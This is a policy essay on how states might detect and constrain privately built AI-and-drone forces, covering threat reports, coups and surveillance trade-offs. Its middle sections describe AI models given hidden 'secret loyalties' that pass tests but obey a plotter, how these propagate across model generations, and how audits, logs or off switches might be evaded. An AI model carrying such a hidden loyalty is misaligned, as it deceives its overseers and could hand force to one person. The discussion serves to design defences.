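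Companies could roughly estimate how many weapons projects they miss by comparing the ones they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that malicious users often work on several platforms and sometimes with several AI models. If two companies each found ten weapons projects and four were the same, a standard estimate of the total would be 10 × 10 / 4 = 25. Together, the companies would have found 16 and missed nine. The real total would probably be higher, because both companies would tend to find the careless users.

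The procurement case shows that routine purchasing work is the easiest to miss. The Moscow buyer asked for supplier searches, price requests and tender documents, and Anthropic admits that these requests looked "individually mundane". He was easier to identify because some of his briefings openly described a way around European trade controls. Someone who claims to be buying a thousand drone motors for a light show might never write anything like that.

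None of the six cases clearly involves a private army. The Chinese users and the Moscow buyer seem to have worked for or with the state, and the Yemeni cell was in territory that the rebels effectively govern. Militias and cartels may be doing this work less often, using other tools, or hiding it better, but we can't tell which from the report.

Anthropic also has a stake in how people read the evidence. The threat report makes its investigators look vigilant, and the drone tests come with an argument for restricting China's access to chips, which would hurt some of its competitors. But a company gains little by admitting that customers used its product to work on a missile. Some security experts disputed an earlier Anthropic report, from November 2025, that Chinese hackers had used Claude to automate most of an attack. They thought it understated the human role, according to TechRadar's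 *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The weapons cases rest on conversations that only Anthropic can read, and the press coverage mostly repeats its account.

OpenAI and Google have published regular threat reports too, but they have focused on other kinds of misuse. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that these networks used AI to speed up old methods without gaining new offensive abilities. Its examples were repression, scams, hacking and covert influence. Two OpenAI reports from 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, are entirely about influence campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is mainly about hackers.

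Weapons engineers probably don't use only Claude. Anthropic's programming tools may attract more of them, or other AI companies may search less for weapons work or keep what they find private. Outsiders can't tell which is true because the companies have no common standard for reporting.

### Must a company tell the police?

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that in the United States and Canada, a company that finds a dangerous customer generally may tell the authorities in an emergency but doesn't have to. A weapons project may not count as an emergency if its drones are months from being ready.

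The question became urgent in Canada after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), OpenAI had already banned the shooter from ChatGPT but had not warned the police. It later promised to change how it refers cases to the police. The Logic reports that the province's premier called the changes "cold comfort" to the people affected.

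Supporters of a legal duty to report threats point out that most American states require therapists to act in some way when a patient poses a serious threat to someone. Fortune (2026) notes that most AI companies already have systems for spotting worrying conversations. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* objects that the companies see only fragments of language. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. A company that feared punishment would probably report anything doubtful and leave the police to sort through it.

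Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Such protocols suit people who talk about hurting someone, but they are poorly suited to a weapons engineer, who may spend months discussing cameras and motors without threatening anybody.

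American lawmakers were still trying to learn how the existing voluntary system works. In a March 2026 letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine how federal agencies and technology companies cooperate to stop extremists from using AI.

A narrower duty could prevent much of the excessive reporting that CIGI fears. The law could require a report only when a company's own investigators conclude that a customer is developing a weapon, much as European shops must report suspicious purchases of explosives ingredients. Police would then receive a file on a project, with linked accounts and perhaps a name, instead of thousands of angry messages. But a company could avoid the duty by not investigating, so the law would also have to specify how thoroughly it must investigate.

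## How could a state police a company that lawfully owns the AI and the machines?

A large robotics company can openly keep a thousand drones that a militia leader would have to hide. Owning computing power, factories and robots is legal, so finding them doesn't prove that the company is forming a private army. The state needs to know whether the company is about to use them as an armed force, and most of the evidence is inside the company, in orders, software changes and private conversations.

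Bans on private armies are also hard to apply to such a company. Britain's ban could cover a company whose staff knowingly run an armed force. But if only the chief executive knows the purpose, and everyone else thinks they are making delivery robots, there may be no association that breaks the law until he gives the order, when it may be too late for the police to stop him.

How close a company already is to having an armed force depends on its business:

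| Company | What it lawfully has | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Computing power and thousands of AI agents | Machines and weapons |
| Robot or drone maker | Factories, stock and often a way to update machines it has sold | Guns or explosives |
| Defence manufacturer | Weapons, permits and test ranges | An excuse for keeping many finished weapons |
| Military contractor | Armed staff, drones and a government's permission | Large factories and, usually, its own AI |

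Explosives controls are much less useful against a defence manufacturer that buys explosives every week than against a lone drone owner.

These businesses are also becoming more closely linked. Opinio Juris (2025) describes technology companies that set up defence divisions or partner with military contractors. RUSI's *From Drones to Data* describes contractors that sell drones, electronic warfare and data services as one package. A single owner could eventually have nearly everything in the table.

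### A coup without accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, go on strike or warn somebody. If AI systems and robots did their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

The argument assumes that AI is better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that robots can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Humanoid robots still mostly move boxes, so the second condition is much further from being met than the first.

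In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why a plotter might need only a small part of the armed forces. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it has already succeeded, because few of them want to fight their colleagues on behalf of the losing side. The plotters therefore capture the radio station, announce that the generals support them and count on nobody objecting. Davidson says that if 10% of an automated army obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis, the 10% would be enough.

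According to the paper, anyone who tried to build a private force today would need many people for a long time, and the authorities would notice. But if AI did the design and robots did the manufacturing, the owner might not have to tell anyone.

In the paper's scenario, a company replaces all its employees with AI, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make a swarm of tiny drones and attack key officials. The factories and robots are in the open throughout, and only the chief executive's plans for them are secret.

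### Secret loyalties

A company that could take over the state's army might not need to build its own. Forethought describes how this could happen through secret loyalties built into AI systems, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. A military robot with a secret loyalty would obey its officers in every test and exercise, but obey someone else during a coup.

Military robots could inherit a hidden loyalty that was introduced long before an army bought them. A company's chief executive could replace its researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, then order those systems to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him. That generation would help design later ones, including the software for military robots, and pass the loyalty on. By the time the army inspects the robots, the loyalty may have been passed down through several generations of AI.

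Human spies have to be recruited one at a time, but every copy of a compromised model has the same loyalty. Any new model it helps train would have that loyalty too, if the method works.

In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very hard to train an AI to deceive its users without anyone noticing. Researchers could already train models to do this, but the deception was crude, and inserting it took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably see. The danger grows as AI takes over that work, because fewer colleagues are there to notice. It also grows if one company gets far ahead, because outside inspectors would have to examine its system with weaker AI.

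### Could a company really defeat a state?

A company that had secretly built 10,000 drones would still face a state's tanks, aircraft and soldiers who had trained together for years. Forethought argues that AI could do so much weapons research in a few months that the state's head start would no longer matter. That might be true of designs, but somebody would still have to manufacture and test the weapons.

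The coup dynamics Singh describes would also favor a company less than a general. Soldiers who hear that their own commanders have taken over may well believe it and stay in barracks. If they see a company's robots around parliament, they have little reason to think that the rest of the army supports the company, and the attack might even unite them against it. A company would therefore have to disable the government and its commanders very quickly. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases, suggests that a surprise attack can do serious damage to a much stronger force. But Russia's army kept fighting afterwards, and a company that wanted to govern would also have to hold territory.

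Factories are hard to hide, but a company can operate a lawful one openly. Forethought recommends that governments supervise factories according to what they could make, regardless of what their owners intend to make. The frequency of inspections then matters a great deal. Suppose a company needs ten days to switch its production lines and build military drones. One surprise visit at a random time in each 90-day period would have only an 11% chance of falling within those ten days. A permanent inspector or a live record of production would be much more likely to catch the switch.

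Suppliers could also help the state by refusing to sell a robot maker chips, magnets, batteries and electricity once an attack began. This would make a long occupation difficult, but it wouldn't stop an attack that lasted only an hour. Suppliers are also unlikely to notice the preparations, because a growing robot company orders more parts every year anyway.

Employees are probably the best protection at present. If each employee who understood an illegal plan had a 1% chance of exposing it, cutting their number from 200 to five would lower the overall chance of exposure from 87% to 5%. The size of the workforce hardly matters if most employees see only a harmless part of the job, as the lorry drivers did in Operation Spiderweb.

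A secret private build-up therefore looks unlikely while factories still need many people. Secret loyalties avoid more of these problems, because the state itself would pay for, arm and deploy the machines. Such loyalties become dangerous only once an army depends heavily on autonomous weapons, so governments have some time to write rules before buying those weapons.

### Private armed drones in Haiti

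Vectus Global, a company with armed drones, is already fighting in Haiti, where criminal gangs control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. It belongs to Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater and chairman of Swarmer. Its contractors use first-person-view (FPV) drones and work with Haitian police in a unit called the Task Force, which began its drone attacks on 1 March 2025.

The Task Force isn't a private army in the strict sense, because a government hired the company. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) identifies the client as the government of Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé. Who gives the orders is less clear. According to reports cited in JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*, the prime minister controls the unit, while the Star-Telegram reports that Vectus supervises it.

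The American role is also unclear. The Star-Telegram reports that the prime minister hired the Task Force with Washington's approval. But in August 2025 a senior White House official said the United States was not paying for or overseeing the contract, according to SOFX. The American ambassador has confirmed that the State Department licensed Vectus to export defence services to Haiti, according to a Human Rights Watch statement quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). These accounts can all be true, because a government can allow a company to work abroad without supervising its work there. The licence still gave Washington a way to impose conditions.

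Coto (2025), of the Associated Press, reported that Vectus was sending nearly 200 people under a one-year deal, but SOFX described a ten-year agreement. Il Post gave about the same number of people in December 2026, while Reuters reported plans to send several hundred fighters and involve the company in collecting taxes. Prince would not say how much he expected to collect. The tax plan may matter more than the number of fighters, because an armed company with its own income from a territory depends less on the government that hired it.

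Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 43 adults and 17 children who were reportedly not gang members. The attacks injured another 738 people. Operations killed almost nine people on average, though one operation can involve several drones. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that the deadliest strike killed 57 people, and that attacks rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January.

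The true number of civilian deaths may be much higher. Relatives of the dead and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. The published totals also depend on somebody deciding who belonged to a gang, which is difficult after an explosion in a crowded neighbourhood. For the first three months of 2026, the UN's office in Haiti counted 69 drone victims from the general population, including five children, according to text quoted in Small Wars Journal. Paton Walsh and Hu (2026) reported for CNN, in *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*, that the Task Force had carried out more than 2,000 strikes by October.

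The campaign has had some military success. The UN said in September that security operations had helped stop the gangs from expanding in the capital and had cleared some areas, Paton Walsh and Hu report. But gangs still controlled the main road north 18 months after Prince promised to open key roads within a year. A clergyman in Haiti told Il Post that the police and soldiers have too few people to stay in the neighbourhoods they recently took. Drones have not solved that problem for a force of 200 contractors and would not solve it for a company acting alone.

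Oversight of the unit has been weak. According to IntelliNews, it is outside the normal supervision of the national police, and a UN office saw no sign that anyone was investigating the deaths. JURIST reports that the international community has received no information about the unit's mandate or members. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to explain who operates the drones and under what law. In the United States, a letter published by Senator Kaine's office requests the State Department's correspondence with Prince and Vectus, and Common Dreams reports that Congressman Joaquin Castro questioned officials about a Pentagon plan to "formalize" coordination with the company.

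Some of what outsiders know about the Task Force comes from people in it. The Star-Telegram reports that one member gave an interview to the Herald. Another source in the unit told Paton Walsh and Hu what one of the strikes had hit. If software replaced the pilots, fewer people could describe a strike or refuse to carry it out.

### Checks inside the company

Forethought recommends that AI companies give employees a secure way to report wrongdoing and protect them from retaliation. Employees also have to recognise wrongdoing. An engineer may think nothing of an order to make a model more responsive to the chief executive. If the law clearly forbade training a model to favour a particular person, the engineer would know that the order was worth reporting. Forethought also suggests that AI systems could alert outside bodies when someone asks for help with a coup, though an owner who controls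 the system could remove that feature.

Logs could partly replace human witnesses. A useful log would record who sent each command to the machines, when they sent it, and which version of the software carried it out. Forethought wants AI companies to review such records along with information about each user's job, because a plot may be visible only across many separate sessions. The company that owns the machines would have to send a copy of each entry to someone outside as it was made, because otherwise the company could edit the log later.

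A log of commands may not be enough to show who was responsible for an autonomous attack. Štandekar (2026), in *PMSCs meet AI-driven swarm drones*, treats accountability as the central problem when military contractors use AI-driven drone swarms. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* explains that a swarm uses a rule to combine what the separate drones detect into a single action, and that engineers and commanders choose this rule long before the flight. The log would therefore have to include design decisions as well as the order to launch.

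Splitting control makes it harder for one person to act alone. For example, a company's robots might accept a large deployment order only if three of five keyholders approved it. An owner who held one key would have to persuade two other people. If each had a 20% chance of reporting the request, the chance that at least one did would be 36%. But the owner usually chooses who holds the keys and can dismiss anyone who objects. So a key required for every such order would have to belong to someone the owner can't appoint or dismiss.

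Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that a loyalty hidden in one supplier's machines wouldn't affect them all. Those suppliers must not rely on the same AI company to design their systems, or the same loyalty could reach every machine. Even then, a plotter who compromised one of three equal suppliers would control a third of the army's machines, well above the 10% that Davidson thinks could be enough. The other two-thirds would help only if they, or human soldiers, actively stopped the compromised third.

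A remote off switch could help a state enforce the ban. The paper proposes one that works through fixed code, so it doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended. The state would have to test the switches, because a manufacturer could leave them out of some machines. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 robots had no working switch. Testing 30 robots at random would have a 26% chance of finding at least one, while testing 300 would have a 95% chance. These figures assume that inspectors choose the robots themselves and that the company hasn't hidden any.

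Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It still expects them to prevent some coups, because many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power wouldn't spend years creating one. That is plausible for a manager who gets a chance by accident, but less reassuring about an owner who designed the company's rules. Checks that outsiders control therefore deserve the most weight.

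### The White House accord

American policy currently relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

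Outside auditors could reduce the risk of secret loyalties if they are allowed to examine how a company trained its models and if they report to someone other than the chief executive. But the six companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so it is too early to tell whether the auditors will look for secret loyalties or ask who can command a company's machines. None of the six companies specializes in making armed drones.

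The private security industry's experience with voluntary rules is discouraging. Its international code of conduct has no legal force, and Opinio Juris (2025) reports that the number of participating states and companies has fallen significantly. International law may not solve this problem, because it was written mainly for states. *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies Compared to Other Privatisation* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that researchers need to look beyond those rules to understand what technology companies do in military AI.

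A government has more power when it is the customer, because it can refuse to buy robots from a company that won't accept audits, outside keyholders and independent tests. It has no such power over a company that sells only to private customers, so it would need a licensing law to regulate that company.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents obey the people they work for only within the law. In high-stakes settings such as government, an agent would refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. The law would place duties on the agents directly, without treating them as people with rights. This would restore some of the protection a country loses when it replaces soldiers, who can refuse unlawful orders, with machines.

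However, copies of an AI model would vary less than people in whether they refuse an order. If each of 100 soldiers independently had a 5% chance of refusing an order to arrest the parliament, there would be a 99% chance that at least one refused. A hundred copies of the same model would tend to give the same answer, so the chance of any refusal might be close to 5%. The government would therefore be relying on one piece of training, which would make the whole force refuse if it worked.

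Deciding what is unlawful can also be hard. In a constitutional crisis, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and a robot may have no way to check who is right. An owner could divide a plot into steps that are each legal, such as building drones, moving them to the capital and charging their batteries. O'Keefe's proposal is therefore more useful against an order to fire on a crowd than against the months of preparation before it.

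Law-following AI is least likely to restrain an owner who can retrain it. Someone who only uses the model has to accept its refusals, but the company that made it has the weights and can train the refusals away, as users of open-weight models often can. Some AI companies also keep versions with few safeguards for their own staff. Law-following AI could therefore be much better at restraining a general who buys robots than at restraining the manufacturer that sells them.

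Some safeguards can make retraining harder. Forethought suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with hidden loyalties, which would force the owner to use people or an unrestricted model for the first step. It also suggests not creating unrestricted models at all, or requiring several people's permission to use them.

It also proposes storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, and almost any change to the files produces a different code. If the robots checked the fingerprint and ran only a version that outside inspectors had approved, the owner couldn't quietly swap in another. But the manufacturer also makes the robot's computer, so inspectors would have to make sure that it performs the check. They also couldn't use the fingerprint to detect a loyalty that was already in the model when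 they approved it.

### How well can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a secret loyalty. Suppose a model behaves normally until it receives one phrase out of a billion billion possibilities. An auditor who tried a million phrases at random would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. The auditor has to look for traces in the model, in the data that trained it, or in the code that produced the data.

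*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) gives some reason for hope. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

The hidden goal in that experiment was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, not to be loyal to a person. The teams knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, and nobody had used a more advanced AI to hide the goal from them. A real auditor might face a company that had done so, and might have to examine many models that have nothing wrong with them.

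Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, Forethought suggests that an internal team could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one. This might catch a rogue employee or a foreign spy, but it would be much weaker against the chief executive, who employs the internal team and could decide which records it sees.

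## What would the monitoring cost, and who would check the state?

A system that monitored purchases of drone parts would mostly flag innocent people, because hardly anyone who buys them is building an army. Suppose a million people buy parts in a year, ten of them are building an armed force, and a test catches 90% of the builders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would get nine correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so a flagged buyer would have roughly a one in 1,100 chance of being a builder.

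The number of buyers is realistic for a large country. Americans had lawfully registered more than a million drones by December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), though some people own several. The number of builders is invented and could easily be lower. If only one of the million buyers were building an armed force, the police would still get 10,000 wrong flags.

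A rich country could afford to check every flag. At one working day each, the checks would occupy about 45 investigators full time. The greater burden would fall on the 10,000 people a year who had to explain a lawful purchase to the police.

### Combining signals

Investigators can do much better if they wait for several signals before acting. Suppose that each further test has the same error rates as the first and that the tests are independent:

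| Signals required | Builders flagged | Innocent buyers flagged | Chance that a flagged buyer is a builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

The price is that the police miss nearly three of the ten builders instead of one.

Independence means that an innocent buyer who triggers one test is no more likely than other innocent buyers to trigger the next. Signals from the same purchase aren't independent, because a light-show company that orders a thousand motors will also make a large payment and receive a heavy delivery. If 80% of the innocent buyers flagged for a large order also trigger a test for large payments, the second test cuts the wrong flags only from 10,000 to 8,000. An investigator who found the same order in three databases and counted it as three signals could become almost certain that the buyer was guilty,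 even though the order is only weak evidence.

A useful second signal has to come from a different activity, such as a suspicious purchase of explosives ingredients, a parent's warning or repeated test crashes. Even then, the two signals can share an innocent cause. A farmer may buy crop-spraying drones and fertiliser that someone else could turn into a bomb, so the police would need to compare farmers with other farmers.

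The harm also depends on what the police do with a flag. They could compare records after one signal, visit the buyer after two and ask for a search warrant after three. In the independent case, they would visit about 100 innocent people and search one innocent person's property. But they would still look through the records of 10,000 innocent buyers, most of whom would never find out.

### The civil-liberties case

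*Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that American drone rules are already reserving the technology for police, government agencies and large companies. Federal restrictions on foreign models will make it harder for ordinary people to buy a drone. Even before those restrictions, the American version of an $800 DJI drone cost three times as much and performed worse.

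Officials have also gained more power over people who already own drones. In February 2026 the Trump administration moved to let Homeland Security officials ban, seize and take down drones. It treated any flight over moving vehicles of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, as a violation of national defence airspace. Stanley fears that such powers will stop people from filming the police, and notes that officers have falsely accused several drone pilots of endangering them.

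Only the authorities can match a Remote ID number to an owner, so a resident can't tell whether a drone overhead belongs to the police, a delivery company or a neighbour. Stanley wants the public to be able to identify government and corporate operators, but at a 2025 conference he heard a police officer call Remote ID "a huge problem for law enforcement" because criminals could use it to recognise police drones.

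Stanley accepts that drones can be dangerous but says that people very rarely fly them with bad intent. Security officials have told him that finding the pilot and talking to them resolves virtually all illegal flights. Authorities had recorded more than 600 drone incursions during the 2026 World Cup by 20 June, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*. If Stanley's contacts are right, nearly all those pilots were careless or ignorant of the rules, so breaking a flight restriction is another weak signal of an attack.

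Much of the ACLU's case is a prediction, and Stanley admits that reports of drones intimidating protesters are hard to confirm. His complaints are mainly about flying and filming, which a search for private armies could leave alone. The amateur photographer in Texas who revealed a slaughterhouse's blood flowing into a waterway needed only one drone, far fewer than a private army would. But the ICE restriction shows how officials can use a security rule against people who want to watch them, and they could misuse a register of drone owners in the same way.

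The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is more concerned about police arming their own machines. American police first killed a suspect with a robot in 2016, when officers in Dallas used one to detonate explosives near a sniper (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). In June 2026, EFF argued that manufacturers' ethics did more than the law to keep weapons off police drones.

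Those ethics may be changing. Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, said on a podcast that it was "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban customers from particular uses. He was answering a question about the military, but EFF fears that police will benefit from the same attitude. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned school trials in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026. Its drones can crash into a gunman or spray him with an irritant. EFF objects that the company's demonstrations used stationary mannequins, and that a real gunman might shoot at the drone and hit children running behind it.

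Police fleets are also growing. Stanley reports that at least 1,500 American departments have drone programmes by EFF's count, and 6,000 by a trade association's. Lipton (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* that hundreds have cleared a regulatory hurdle to sending drones on emergency calls. Those programmes are for surveillance, but a department that already has drones and pilots would find it easier to add weapons later.

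### Could the state itself become harder to resist?

A government that could see and disable every private machine would be well placed to stop a militia, but also to cancel an election. It could ground journalists' drones before sending its own robots against a crowd, and use its register to choose which workshops to raid first. State officials can attempt a takeover too, and they would already have the monitoring system. The people who build that system can't choose which officials will later control it.

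The public's protection against tyranny comes mostly from courts, people who can record what officials do, and soldiers and police who can refuse an order. A monitoring system does the most damage when it weakens these protections. Private armies are not a safeguard against tyranny, because a force that answers to one rich owner is no more accountable than one that answers to a dictator.

It therefore matters whether the state can only track private machines or can also switch them off. If it has a register but no switch, it has to send officers to the warehouse, and a judge or the officers can refuse. A central switch removes that check. Separate switches for each manufacturer, with a court order required for each use, would be slower against a real attack but much harder for one official to abuse.

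### Which safeguards exist?

Supporters of monitoring can offer five safeguards. Something like each of them exists, but usually for a narrower purpose:

| Safeguard | Nearest existing example | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that spare small owners | Beijing's limit of three drones per address, which is too low to spare many people | Unknown |
| Warrants | Ohio and several other American states, for some police drone searches | Unknown |
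| Deletion of records | American rule on intercepted drone signals, generally after 180 days | Too early to tell |
| Independent inspectors | French judges, who review the dissolution of armed groups | Groups won 10 of 39 challenges |
| Limits on the state's armed robots | San Francisco and North Dakota | Little evidence |

A threshold could reduce false positives more than a second signal does. Suppose only 2,000 of the million buyers keep more than 50 drones in one place, and all ten builders are among them. The original test would then produce nine correct flags and about 20 wrong ones. The real number of wrong flags would probably be higher, because a lawful owner of 500 drones looks more like a builder than a hobbyist does. A builder could also divide the stock between many addresses to stay below the threshold. Still, the other 998,000 buyers would never enter the system.

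Sellers could also report only that an order had passed the limit, and identify the buyer when a judge required it. The proposed workload reports for data centres would similarly leave out customers' data.

Requiring a warrant means a judge must approve a search before officers can act on a flag. A judge who understood the calculation should refuse to authorise a search based on a single flag with a 0.09% chance of being right. The recent American laws cover a different problem, police using drones to search. Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026) reports that Ohio now requires a warrant for a drone search wherever officers would need one to search in person, with several exceptions. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a bill in that state would require a warrant before a police robot entered private property, except in an emergency.

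Deleting records limits what a future government can inherit, but it also helps anyone who builds a private army slowly. Under the American rule of July 2026, police must generally delete intercepted drone communications within 180 days. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists exceptions for criminal investigations and lawsuits, and says that agencies must keep a searchable audit trail for at least six years. Operation Spiderweb took 18 months to prepare. Under such a limit, Russian investigators could never have looked back over more than about a third of that time unless they had already opened a case. An article in Lawfare makes a similar complaint about the deletion rules for the American military, which used stored drone signals to recognise patterns before Congress tightened those rules.

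The same American rule provides for no independent inspector. The FBI can suspend an officer or agency that misuses its powers, and anyone it suspends can ask for a review. According to the text of the rule on Lexaris, the reviewer also works for the Justice Department but must have taken no part in the original decision. The review does more to protect police from unfair suspension than to protect the public from police abuses.

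The French figures are better evidence that outside review can change results, since groups won about a quarter of their challenges. But they don't show how many unjustified dissolutions went unchallenged. People can challenge only the decisions they know about, so judges would be little help to buyers whose records the police had compared without telling them. An inspector would need the power to open those files without waiting for a complaint.

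### Limits on police robots

San Francisco's supervisors approved lethal police robots in 2022, then banned deadly force by robots later that year. EFF considers that ban too narrow. It wants a rule that covers both drones and ground robots and also forbids weapons such as pepper spray, rubber bullets and tasers. Lipton and Hussain (2026) say in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the department expanded its use of unarmed drones faster than its written policy and evaded local and state oversight.

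North Dakota's law began as a complete ban on armed drones, but a lobbyist got the wording changed to allow "less lethal" weapons, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. A 2024 California bill would have banned making, selling or operating armed robots, with no exemption for police. DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Putman's *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones* reports that Newsom pointed out that police sometimes use robots to drive armed suspects out of a barricaded building without risking officers.

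Newsom's example is a reasonable case for a narrow exception. It doesn't require police to have autonomous weapons or a large armed fleet. The Policing Project, which drafts model rules for police, recommends that regulations list the permitted uses of robots in detail, so that individual departments don't decide for themselves.

Some bills would make the imbalance worse. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes proposals that restrict civilians but exempt police or their bomb squads, while a Montana bill would have covered local police too. Guariglia wrote in EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (November 2026) that no laws protected Americans from armed police drones and robots. That goes slightly too far, given North Dakota's law and the federal ban on flying armed drones. But the FAA can grant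 exceptions to the federal ban, which doesn't cover ground robots.

Congress has considered limits on federal agencies too. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would require human judgement over lethal force and bar the military from using AI to monitor or target people in the United States. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long range drones* (2026) covers a similar proposal for the Department of Homeland Security.

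### Who may stop a drone in flight?

Police can defend the places a private army is likely to attack instead of trying to find the army early. Until recently, most American police could not lawfully defend them against drones, because jamming a drone, taking over its controls or shooting it down can break federal laws on communications, computer hacking and the destruction of aircraft. Only a few federal agencies were exempt.

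Congress extended the exemption to state and local police in the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025, and the detailed rule took effect on 1 July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two certificates. The first covers detecting drones and warning their pilots, and officers can earn it online. The second covers disabling drones and usually requires a two-week course at an FBI centre in Alabama.

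A certified officer may disable a drone only if it poses a credible threat and the response is proportionate. HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026) reports that a history of incursions at a site is never enough by itself, and something must suggest that this particular drone is dangerous now. Supervisors can order the officer to hold back, but they can't order him to act if he thinks the conditions aren't met, and the department may not punish him for refusing in good faith.

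Very few officers have these powers. *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck* (Rohlfing, 2026) reports that the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July, in a country with more than 18,500 police and prison agencies. The government expects about 150 agencies, less than 1% of the total, to qualify to disable drones within two years. These agencies can help their neighbours, but a drone attack may last only minutes, so help could arrive too late.

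Rohlfing wants states to teach the course under federal supervision. In October, 29 governors asked for more training, according to Walsh's *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (2026). Crenshaw and Roberti, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (2026), call the present capacity insufficient but want safeguards against interference with lawful communications. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that the wireless industry's association has challenged the legal basis for police jamming.

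The notice rules also make predictable targets easier to protect. Police must normally give 30 days' notice of an operation to disable drones and file a plan a week before it starts. They can meet those deadlines for a stadium, and can get a standing plan for up to a year for a power station. A politician who decides on Monday to give a speech on Friday is harder to protect. Guidepost Solutions' *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act* points out that the Act gives private organisations no power to disable drones, so the owners of likely targets can't do it themselves when the police can't.

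### Drones that send no radio signal

Many counter-drone systems listen for the radio link between a drone and its pilot, then jam it or take it over. Autonomy Global's *The Reports of My Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated* defends the radio industry, but concedes that such systems fail against drones that steer by camera or through a fibre-optic cable. Police can still jam satellite navigation, but this doesn't stop drones that navigate without it.

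The detector maker Rohde & Schwarz acknowledges in *Countering drones* that autonomous drones require other equipment, such as radar or acoustic sensors. But radar can confuse a small drone with a bird, cameras need a clear view, and microphones work poorly in a noisy city. In 2019 the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Counter-Drone Systems* found that significant challenges remained unsolved, and independent results against radio-silent drones are still scarce. The American military has tested one system against them in Arizona, but CUAS Hub's *US JCO Tests AARTOS at Yuma Proving Ground* gives only the maker's and distributor's account of its success.

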